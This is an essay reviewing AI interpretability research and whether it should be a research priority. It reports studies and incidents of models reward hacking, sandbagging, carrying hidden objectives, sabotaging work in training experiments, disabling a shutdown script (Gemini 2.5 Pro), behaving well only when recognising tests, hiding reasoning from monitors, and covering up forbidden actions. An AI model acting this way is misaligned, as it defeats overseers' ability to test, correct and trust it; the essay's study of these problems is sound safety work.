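Developers can also steer a model by altering its activations while it writes. For example, they can add a multiple of the difference-in-means numbers, or turn up one feature of a sparse autoencoder. Wu and colleagues compared steering with two ordinary methods, prompting the model and fine-tuning it (training it further on examples). The task was to make two small Gemma models bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to unrelated instructions.

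Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. A fluent answer that ignored the concept therefore earned nothing. Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method could detect a concept in a text, measured by how often a text with the concept scored higher than one without it:

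| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a new method trained on both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

The probes were among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering the model, so a pattern that reveals a concept may be little use for controlling it. Their lead in detection doesn't mean much, because a program that only counted words did nearly as well, which suggests that the task was easy. Prompting had an advantage in steering because developers train these models to follow instructions, but it would have the same advantage for a developer choosing between the methods.

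Poor labels explain some of the sparse autoencoders' failure. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose a feature for each concept, the detection score rose to 0.917, though steering didn't improve. Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to the tags that people put on their posts on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. With labels from several of these sites, the features steered about as well as LoRA, but less well than prompting. The researchers kept only the best matches, so their result shows that some features steer well, but not that a developer could find one for whatever behaviour needs correcting. Jørgensen and Hansen also regard steering as a controlled way of damaging a model, and think it is more useful in research than in products.

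### Searching for hidden flaws

A developer can't build a probe for a flaw that nobody suspects. Researchers study the search for such flaws with auditing games, in which they train a model to have a hidden flaw and auditors try to find out what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) mentions two games with human auditors. In one, by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in how its training rewarded it. In the other, by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

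People can't repeat a game once they know the answer, so it is hard to learn from a few teams how much each tool contributed. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. They made 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 flaws, such as inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to admit the flaw. The auditor could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It made 16 attempts on each model with each tool, and an attempt succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

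The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with chat alone. The three best tools, all black-box, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. With these tools, a second model wrote many varied prompts, and the auditor saw all the responses. White-box tools helped mainly on the models that were easiest to audit, where five of them averaged 46.9% success, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models trained more strongly against confessing, they lowered success by nearly 4 percentage points on average. The worst tool, which steered the model towards honesty, had a success rate of 22.3% overall. The steered models often confessed to flaws they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time investigating them.

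White-box tools sometimes helped a great deal. In one model biased against AI regulation, the auditor found the bias once in 16 attempts with chat alone. It succeeded eight times with a sparse autoencoder, whose active features concerned regulation and criticism of governments, and 14 times with an activation oracle. But it succeeded 15 times with each of two of the black-box tools.

The auditor also missed clues. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problems. The sparse autoencoder's features pointed to competitive programming, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The clinicians who saw heatmaps of patients' bones had a similar problem. A more capable auditor than Haiku 4.5 might use the same tools better.

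### When a model's own explanation is enough

Instead of reading a model's activations, a developer could ask it why it made a decision. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, tested when this works. The researchers, at Carnegie Mellon University, trained 720 copies of a small Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Each rule used between one and four of the ten facts in a case, such as a car's colour or horsepower. A third of the models learned to explain their true rule, a third learned to explain a false one, and a third had no training in explaining themselves. An AI auditor saw ten decisions, with or without help from a tool, and then predicted others. Its accuracy was:

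| What the auditor saw besides ten decisions | True explanations | No training in explaining | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanations | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Feature attributions (best method) | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Circuit diagrams | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

When the model's answers were truthful, questioning it worked best. When they weren't, feature attributions were the only white-box method that reliably helped. They estimated how much each fact influenced the decision, while most other tools showed which facts were in the case, whether or not the model used them. The attributions also helped the auditor identify which facts mattered, even when it couldn't work out the exact rule.

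Zhong and colleagues prove an upper limit on what any such tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I ÷ 2)

Here I is the information about the model's decision that the tool's output adds to the new case and the decisions and explanations the auditor already has. It is measured in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms. If I is 0.02, the best possible auditor gains at most √0.01 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. If I is zero, the tool can't help. Guo and colleagues' proof that explanations add nothing for an ideal reasoner doesn't rule out a gain here, because the auditor doesn't already know the model's internal states.

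The rules in this experiment were artificial and the model was small. But *How to train your model organism* (2026) found a related pattern in models with planted biases in clinical questions. Black-box audits were more successful on models whose written reasoning mentioned the bias, with a correlation of 0.79. White-box tools are therefore most useful when a model's written output doesn't reveal what it is doing.

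### Behaviour that nobody planted

Testing white-box tools on planted flaws may make them look more useful than they are. If researchers train a model to keep a secret word, that word may be active internally even when nothing in the conversation refers to it, which makes it stand out. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested the tools on odd behaviour that nobody had planted.

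Researchers collected thousands of cases of unexpected behaviour in language models and tested which changes to the prompt affected it. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30. The familiar names had apparently caused the error. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 some of these cases and asked it to predict whether a particular change to the prompt would affect the behaviour. It had either the transcript alone or the transcript and the results of up to five queries to a white-box tool.

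Activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders all failed to improve the predictions. The result was similar when models from OpenAI and Google made the predictions, and it held after another Claude model spent a night looking for better ways to use the tools. The tools' outputs usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. The natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the changes that made a difference.

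A developer wouldn't need a white-box tool for these cases, because anyone who can run the model can make the change and see the result. Karvonen and colleagues chose them because the answers could be checked, and argue that failure here is a bad sign for cases where nobody can run such an experiment. Their argument seems reasonable for questions about causes, but the tools might still be good at revealing something simpler, such as whether the model has recognised that it is being tested.

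### Use before release

Anthropic audits its models before release, and reading transcripts can already reveal a lot. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the company's researchers trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data. They didn't train these versions to hide the sabotage. An automated tester generated about 2,100 conversations, and a human auditor had two hours to tell the saboteurs from two harmless versions.

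The auditor got all five right. It could identify only one saboteur from the tester's summaries and scores, and caught the others by reading the most suspicious conversations. Some of these contained explicit statements that the model meant to commit sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues warn that the audit might miss a model that hides its aims, or one that recognises a test and behaves well only during it.

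In audits of two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used its natural language autoencoder, which describes a model's activations in text, to look for signs that the models recognized they were being tested. In one simulated scenario, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and discovers information it could use to blackmail the engineer. In some runs, the model did nothing wrong and wrote nothing about a test, but the tool described the scenario as constructed. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the tool found signs of this awareness 16% of the time, although the model never wrote about it. It found them 26% of the time on problems from SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding test, and less than 1% of the time in ordinary conversations.

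If these figures are right, transcripts alone make the tests look more reliable than they are. The low figure for ordinary conversations suggests that the tool doesn't detect suspicion everywhere, but those conversations differ from coding tests in many other ways. The tool's descriptions are also sometimes false, and one included a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Researchers can easily catch this kind of error by checking the transcript, but false claims about a model's reasoning are harder to check. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes in the descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods.

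The company also tested the tool in an auditing game. A version of Claude Haiku 3.5 had a hidden motivation that led to dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Without access to the training data, auditors with the tool identified the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts. Auditors without the tool succeeded in less than 3% of attempts, even with other interpretability tools.

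The tool's clearest practical result was helping researchers find out why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. Someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the responses in the original language, an error that a developer can correct. But Karvonen and colleagues found that Claude Opus could guess this cause from a description of the behaviour alone, as it could in the three other case studies published with the tool. The tool may still have saved time by pointing researchers to the right guess. In its account of the tool, Anthropic doesn't mention delaying, changing or cancelling a release because of what the tool revealed.

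According to Karvonen and colleagues, Anthropic's published assessments of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 also use white-box tools to look for things the models don't write down, such as awareness of being tested or reasoning about how a grader will score them. Most of the findings come with warnings about how far to trust them, since nobody knows the right answers to check them against.

These accounts of practical use come from the company that builds and sells the models. Outsiders can't easily repeat the work because, as Orgad and colleagues point out, most interpretability methods need direct access to a model's weights and activations, which companies often keep private. Developers do publish unfavourable results. Anthropic staff helped write both *AuditBench* and the study of unplanted behaviour, and the DeepMind team reported its disappointment with sparse autoencoders. Published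 results from a company's release audit, run both with and without white-box tools, would be even more informative.

### Reasoning that models don't write down

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. This works only if the written reasoning includes what influences the models. Anthropic says its recent models increasingly suspect that its safety scenarios are tests, sometimes without writing this down. Karvonen and colleagues found many behaviours in such models whose causes were hard to predict even from the written reasoning. The reasoning sometimes misrepresented what had influenced the answer.

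This is the main reason developers expect white-box tools to become more important. Orgad and colleagues go further and argue that nobody can fully establish a model's aims without interpretability, because models with different aims may behave the same way in tests.

Researchers have shown that probes can detect harmful requests with little compute and that white-box tools sometimes help auditors find planted flaws. Researchers have much less evidence that these tools can uncover a dangerous aim that a model developed in ordinary training but doesn't express. Karvonen and colleagues repeated their prediction test on a model that writes out its reasoning, and again none of the tools helped.

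The amount of computation required also limits what developers can do. Anthropic's natural language autoencoder generates hundreds of words or word fragments for every activation it processes, which makes it impractical to use on all of a long transcript or for large-scale monitoring during training. Smith and colleagues recommend linear probes for routine monitoring because they take little computation. But a probe detects only what its developer has trained it to detect, so someone has to suspect the problem first.

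## Whether interpretability should be a research priority

In December 2017, four researchers at NIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, debated whether the field needs interpretability. Rich Caruana and Patrice Simard argued that it does, and Kilian Weinberger and Yann LeCun argued that it doesn't. Caruana could point to the pneumonia model, because ordinary tests would not have caught its mistake about asthma. LeCun thought that thorough testing matters more than explanations, and that people given the choice will take a more accurate model over a more interpretable one.

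Since then the argument has moved from models that predict deaths or defaults to language models that can act on their own. It is also an argument about money and careers, because people who spend years on interpretability can't spend them on other ways of making AI safe. The case for giving it priority runs roughly like this:

1. People's inability to understand AI models causes serious harm, or soon will.
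2. Interpretability would reduce that harm.
3. No cheaper method would reduce it as much.
4. The research can succeed in time.
5. Therefore, more effort should go into interpretability.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the field may already have enough researchers.

### Whether opacity does the harm

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei, who runs Anthropic, attributes many of the risks of AI to opacity. He points out that nobody programs a language model's behaviour directly, so its developers can't predict everything it will do or rule out that it will deceive them. They can discover a jailbreak, a prompt that tricks the model into breaking its rules, only by trying it. If they could see what dangerous knowledge the model contains, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically. Opacity also keeps models out of work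 such as mortgage decisions, where the law requires lenders to give reasons. And it keeps people from agreeing on how dangerous AI is, because nobody can observe a model planning a deception.

When he wrote this, Amodei accepted that nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking outside artificial settings. There is now more reason to worry, as *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

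These incidents show that models nobody fully understands can do harm, but it is harder to show that the lack of understanding is to blame. The philosopher Maya Krishnan raised this doubt in *Against Interpretability* (2020), before chatbots were in wide use. Krishnan argues that interpretability is an unclear concept and that people want it only as a means to other ends, such as being justified in relying on a model or knowing that it doesn't discriminate. A long record of correct predictions can justify relying on a model, and checking the training data and results can reveal discrimination, so neither goal requires understanding the model.

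The best reply to Krishnan is again the pneumonia model. Krishnan's remedies work when the data contain evidence of the fault, but more hospital records would only have confirmed the rule about asthma. The objection to the concept of interpretability is weaker, since researchers can look for a model's hidden objective without first agreeing on what interpretability is. Still, Krishnan is right that anyone who wants to prioritize interpretability has to compare it with the other remedies.

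### Finding a problem and ruling one out

Amodei hopes for something like a brain scan for AI, which developers would use to check a model for a wide range of problems, and then use again after retraining it. He admits that there is still a gap between understanding a model's concepts and circuits and using that knowledge to make the model safer. In the audits described earlier, white-box tools sometimes helped people find planted flaws, but there is much less evidence that they uncover dangerous aims nobody planted.

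A scan that finds nothing may also be worth less than it seems. Henry (2026), a computer science student's essay in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind's interpretability team as optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend), "but failure to do so tells us little."

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is deceptive. A scan detects 60% of deceptive models and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If it raises an alarm, the chance that the model is deceptive becomes:

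(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 75%

If it finds nothing, the chance becomes:

(0.2 × 0.4) ÷ (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 9.5%

The alarm would probably stop a release. The clean result halves the risk to one in ten, but most people wouldn't put a model with that chance of being deceptive in charge of anything important. If the model is good at hiding and the scan detects only 20% of such models, a clean result lowers the chance from 20% to 17.4%. Nobody knows the detection rate for models that became deceptive by themselves, because nobody has a collection of them to test.

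Interpretability can therefore reduce harm by exposing particular faults long before anyone can use it to certify that a model is safe. Henry argues that the research is worth doing whether the risk of catastrophe is high or low, since it would help people notice a danger or learn that there isn't one. That is a good reason to do some of it, but whether to make it a priority depends on how much people should spend on it, and Henry also says that this amount should depend on how likely a catastrophe is.

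### Cheaper ways to the same ends

In the 2023 essay *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, the AI safety researcher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie reviewed the ways interpretability is supposed to make AI safer and concluded that other methods could achieve most of these goals better. For example, recording a model deceiving someone is enough to convince politicians that a model can deceive people.

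Even some supporters of the field concede much of this. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts of Stanford calls interpretability one of his favourite research areas but says that it has not come close to making AI safer. He gives the example of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and found the causes by informal analysis. They fixed it by changing the training and the standing instructions and, as far as the public knows, did not need to identify any circuits inside the model.

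Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports a similar case in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down while it was solving maths problems, which looked like an attempt at self-preservation. They read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. When they added to the prompt that the shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. They had planned to use more elaborate methods if necessary, but stopped because the simplest ones had worked. Other researchers later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt, so the same explanation may not cover every model.

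Google DeepMind also gives an example in which simpler methods failed. On Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 unexpectedly stopped misbehaving. It had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern in its activations associated with this recognition and subtracted it. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. Writing more realistic tests would have been difficult, partly because the model could tell when another language model had written the text.

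This is probably the best reply to Segerie from work on a commercial model, but it supports the third premise less directly than it seems to. The researchers derived the pattern from a single pair of contrasting prompts and understood little about what was going on in the model. Google DeepMind describes the project as using a model's internals for control instead of understanding. Subtracting the pattern may also have produced some of the 8% itself, if the pattern included something related to misbehaviour. Google DeepMind doesn't think this happened, but says researchers need to check for it.

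The other reply to Segerie is that the simpler methods may stop working. The investigation of Gemini depended on the model writing down the relevant reasoning. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, developers will learn less from reading what models write, and there will be fewer good alternatives to inspecting activations.

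If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would have large, varied teams of people and AIs try to make the model misbehave, and would rely mainly on what they found. He would also invest seriously in interpretability, because he expects such testing to break down as models take on more important work and people have more reason to attack them. This seems a fair reading of the evidence. The third premise is false today for many problems, but it may become true for some of the most dangerous ones.

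### Whether people can understand something so large

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the field is attempting something close to impossible. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes. An explanation that a person can keep in mind takes up perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is under a billionth of the size. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably build a far smaller model that does the same thing. They can't, so the paragraph must leave out most of what matters, and it will tend to leave out the rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

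Hendrycks and Hiscott compare models to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following each molecule. They also point to the field's record. In 2021, researchers found that a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but on a different dataset it responded most strongly to other kinds. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, did a single task. When they slightly changed the task's format, the parts they had identified explained less of the result.

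Potts replies that biologists haven't given up on understanding living things, and that a neural network should be much easier to understand because it is a closed, deterministic system that people designed and built.

This is a good argument that networks are easy to study. Researchers can record every number inside a model and repeat an experiment as often as they like, which no biologist can do with a brain. But it doesn't answer the point about compression, because a system can be fully open to inspection and still have no short description. A more direct answer is that researchers don't need to explain the whole model at once. For example, it took one sentence to explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered in the wrong language. The compression argument is therefore a weak objection to using interpretability to diagnose a particular fault, but a much stronger one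 to using it to show that a model has no dangerous faults, since that would require explaining the rare cases too.

Researchers at Google DeepMind reached a similar view from their own work. They think networks have some readable structure, which accounts for the main influences on behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. In their view, the field's successes have come from studying the readable structure, and researchers have made little progress on the rest.

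### Neurons with one main job

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued that networks are far more readable than almost everyone had assumed. Cammarata works at Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the Alzheimer's study, and had helped establish the view he now rejects. According to that view, a network with more concepts to store than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron, an arrangement called superposition. Researchers would have to untangle the concepts before studying the network, and they developed sparse autoencoders largely to do this.

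The best-known evidence was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata re-examined the model and concluded that the neuron was detecting a V shape common to both. Researchers had also found almost no understandable neurons in the model's final layer. Cammarata retrained the model with more modern design features, keeping its size and data the same, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were then easy to interpret.

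Cammarata thinks most of the remaining confusion comes from the way neurons develop during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it detected two unrelated things.

Cammarata's estimates for language models come from preliminary checks on Qwen3-32B, an open model. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts the two directions separately. About 90% of these directions have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, though with weaker tools and an older model. The new figures depend on how weak an activation must be for researchers to ignore it, and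 on what counts as one job. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

*Media Monitor* reported that Potts called it little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to predict models' behaviour from their weights, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

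Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be right, because they measure different things. Researchers might be able to say what most neurons do without being able to explain how thousands of them together produce a particular answer.

Later work bears on how many neurons that would involve. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the essay's technical companion, describes neurons as sparse, meaning that only some of them matter at any moment. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) describes a test of this on one model. For each piece of text, the test kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in a layer (7.8%) and set the rest to zero. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

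The pseudonymous inneratom-ai then ran a similar test on 23 models of different sizes, measuring how many neurons each had to keep to stay within the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models got larger. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about 20 times as many as the smallest. A person following a single step of the calculation therefore has more neurons to consider in a larger model, even if each one is easy to describe.

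If Cammarata is right, researchers could at least study neurons directly, without training a second network to untangle them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether this is useful for safety. The neurons they selected generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods, and the neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models.

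Neurons also helped to explain why training a model to forget hazardous knowledge ("unlearning") often fails. Most methods Shone and Dunlap tested seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A company that relied on a low score on a test of that knowledge could be badly misled. This finding is a better argument for understanding models than the detection results are, because it could change whether a company considers its model safe to release.

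Nanda's doubts predate the essay. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead because he sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AIs are thinking. If 2% to 4% of neurons remain unexplained, a dangerous behaviour could depend on them. It could also depend on an unusual combination of neurons that each look harmless. Cammarata has given researchers a good reason to look at neurons again, but hasn't shown that doing so could rule out a hidden danger.

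### Whether it can succeed in time

In 2025, Amodei bet that interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, or by 2030 to 2035. He also thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If both forecasts were right, such systems could arrive three to nine years before anyone could diagnose them reliably.

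Amodei calls this a race and uses it as a reason to put more people into interpretability. It could also be a reason to put them into other work, since research that arrives too late doesn't help. He replies that the race isn't all or nothing, because each advance lets developers diagnose somewhat more. He also wants to delay the most powerful systems. If export controls on chips kept the United States and its allies a year or two ahead of China, they could use some of that lead to work on interpretability before building those systems. On his own dates, though, a two-year delay would move the systems to 2029 at the latest, which is still before 2030. His case therefore depends on partial progress being useful, on powerful AI taking longer than he feared, or on the research going faster than he expected.

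Anthropic's nearer-term goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. That still looks ambitious in December 2026. In the company's own study of unplanned behaviour, several of its best tools didn't help predict the behaviour's cause.

Automation could speed up interpretability research. Cammarata proposes having AI agents run experiments on neurons on a huge scale, and Google DeepMind says agents can already carry out some investigations. But the same agents may speed up the development of more capable models, so automation doesn't obviously help interpretability catch up. People would also have to trust the agents' reports.

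Interpretability can also help the other side in Amodei's race by making models more capable. To show that the field is useful, Potts lists discoveries about how networks work that led to better image and language models. More capable models are good for many purposes, but they also leave less time to get the safety research ready.

Potts's list also uses an inconsistent definition of interpretability. He counts informal analysis of how models behave as interpretability when it leads to better models, but he says he has no success story to point to in safety, even though the same kind of analysis fixed GPT-4o's sycophancy. If such analysis counts, interpretability has already helped with safety, but the term then covers much of ordinary debugging, which hardly needs to be promoted as a research priority. A narrower definition that covers only work on a model's internals would leave interpretability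 with fewer successes both in improving models and in safety.

A project that will probably fail can still deserve support if success would be valuable enough. Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center, wants to develop algorithms that analyse a network's weights to predict its behaviour. Henry quotes Christiano as giving this a 5% or 10% chance of succeeding "in a game-changing way" and still considering it probably the most promising approach for the effort it takes. Anyone who agrees can reject the fourth premise as it stands and still want more of this research.

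### Measurable results or full understanding

In a December 2025 essay, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer networks. The researchers were disappointed with their own progress and other people's. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging new versions by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations. In hindsight, they couldn't tell how useful a somewhat smaller error was. They learned more from practical tests, such as the one on harmful requests described earlier.

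They now start from a goal that would help artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) turn out well. They choose a proxy task, a test they can run today that should show progress towards the goal. For example, the goal might be to stop models from behaving differently when they recognise that they are being tested, and the proxy task might be to suppress that behaviour in a current model. Researchers try the simplest methods first and develop new ones only when those fail. They can still follow their curiosity, but the team aims to find out within about two weeks whether an idea is working.

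A proxy task can also mislead researchers. A lie detector that only catches models that write "I should lie now" would score perfectly on a test where every lying model writes this, but it would miss any model that lies without saying so. Google DeepMind therefore tells researchers to keep asking how they could succeed at the task without achieving the goal.

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the aim that Google DeepMind gave up. Gao compares testing a model from outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, each of which reveals little and may mislead the programmer. Gao compares understanding the mechanism to using a debugger, which shows programmers mistaken assumptions they didn't know they were making. Gao also expects future AI to look very different from current models. A method that works now may fail without warning on a new kind of model,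 and people who know why it works have a better chance of predicting the failure.

Gao thinks ambitious research can be measured as well. In 2022, researchers traced how a small language model did one simple task to more than two dozen of its attention heads, the parts that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the explanation involved over 1,500 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, they did this by training new models with most connections absent, and they haven't shown that it works in a commercial model. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding that Gao knows of.

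An obvious objection is that no human could hold in mind everything a large model has learned. The more limited aim of answering particular questions well, given enough time, is close to what Google DeepMind is doing. But to be certain of even one answer, a researcher would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates it.

Another criticism of the turn to measurable results is that people can't plan discoveries. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks us to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict, before they had thought of their theories, how those theories would change the world within ten years. In the essay's appendix, the team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important insights and that some of the field should do it. But the team believes that researchers already choose such work more often than its value justifies, because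 they enjoy it.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that studying a model's internals takes extra work that black-box methods don't require. If researchers judge both by the same scores, the interpretability projects that survive will be those that beat the black-box methods, whether or not they helped anyone understand anything. Google DeepMind answers that a task can test understanding directly. Researchers can run an auditing game, or predict how a change to the prompt will alter the model's behaviour and then check. This seems right, but it leaves out understanding that doesn't yet lead to any prediction, which may well be what early work on a hard problem produces.

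### Judging research by the decisions it enables

Orgad and colleagues propose a standard for the whole field called actionability. Research is actionable if it produces an insight about a model that leads people to do something outside interpretability that they would not otherwise have done. They rate research on concreteness, which is how precisely it specifies the action, and validation, which is how well it shows that the action works. A paper that gives and tests a method for correcting a false fact in a model rates high on both, while one that says its findings "could inform safety research" rates low.

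The words "would not otherwise have done" make this a demanding standard. Anthropic's natural language autoencoder helped researchers find the translation error in Claude Opus 4.6's training data, but they might have guessed the cause without it. If so, the discovery does little to meet the standard. To find out how often a tool changes decisions, a company would need to give the same problems to one team with the tool and another without it.

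Orgad and colleagues blame the shortage of such research partly on incentives. Researchers can publish a new method without showing that it is useful, while reviewers may dismiss an application as mere engineering. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who considered the work insufficiently actionable. Many studies also use small models and artificial tasks, such as predicting a single next word, so their results may not apply to the models people use.

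Orgad and colleagues' proposal partly answers Krishnan. If researchers name the decision they want to improve and the people who will make it, they can compare their method with alternatives without settling what interpretability means. Orgad and colleagues still want exploratory research to continue, since useful methods have come from work that had no application at first. So their proposal doesn't determine how much a funder should spend on exploration.

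Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction as Google DeepMind's. For years its main aim was to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that over the past year the team had turned towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team will look for misaligned aims that models don't write down, and trace the causes of unwanted behaviour. It will also continue some basic research on how models think and generalise.

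Google DeepMind attributed its change partly to disappointing results. Lindsey starts from Anthropic's need to explain past incidents and to monitor models that reveal less in writing. Both teams still consider the work valuable. But only 20 months after Amodei predicted a reliable scan for AI, his company's researchers no longer focus mainly on complete understanding. This is some evidence against relying on that scan, though a team under pressure to investigate incidents might postpone long-term research even if it were going well.

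### What one more researcher adds

Somebody can believe that interpretability has been enormously valuable and that nobody else should go into it. Suppose the first researchers in a field make the easiest discoveries, so that its total value grows with the square root of their number. In an invented example, 100 people work on interpretability and 9 on some other kind of safety research:

| Field | Researchers | Total value | Total value | Added by the next researcher |
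|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 100 | 60 × √100 | 600 | 3.0 |
| Other safety research | 9 | 30 × √9 | 90 | 4.9 |

Interpretability has produced nearly seven times as much value, but the next researcher would do more good in the other field. The opposite could be true of a project that needs many people before it produces anything, as a large attempt to reverse-engineer a whole model might. Each new researcher on such a project could add more than the one before.

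Nobody has measured these curves, and even the number of researchers is uncertain. Wiblin says hundreds of people work on mechanistic interpretability, up from a handful five years earlier. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that 30 to 60 full-time equivalents worked on pragmatic interpretability. Google DeepMind says it finds it hard to tell whether reverse-engineering is overcrowded.

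Much of the dispute looks less severe once one asks where the extra researchers would come from:

| Source | Would like less of | Would like more of |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Attention to new model releases | Interpretability of all kinds |
| AI Frontiers | Explaining models neuron by neuron | Studying patterns across many neurons, and other AI research |
| Google DeepMind | Curiosity-driven work without a test | Safety problems with measurable results |
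| Potts | Concentration on AI safety | Theory, better models and other scientific questions |

Amodei's and Google DeepMind's positions here are compatible. An engineer who moves to interpretability from a team that trains larger models might do a lot of good, even if a safety researcher who moves to it from testing models would do little. Hendrycks and Hiscott disagree with Amodei, since they want to scale down the research he wants to expand. But the alternative they prefer, which Hendrycks helped develop, also reads and changes a model's activations, and the subtraction that worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a method of that kind.

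### Disagreements about facts and about goals

Google DeepMind and Gao both want advanced AI to be safe, but they disagree about what it will be like. Google DeepMind thinks that if dangerous systems arrive soon, they will resemble current language models, so methods that work now have a good chance of working then. Gao expects such systems to be very different. This disagreement is factual, but nobody can settle it yet.

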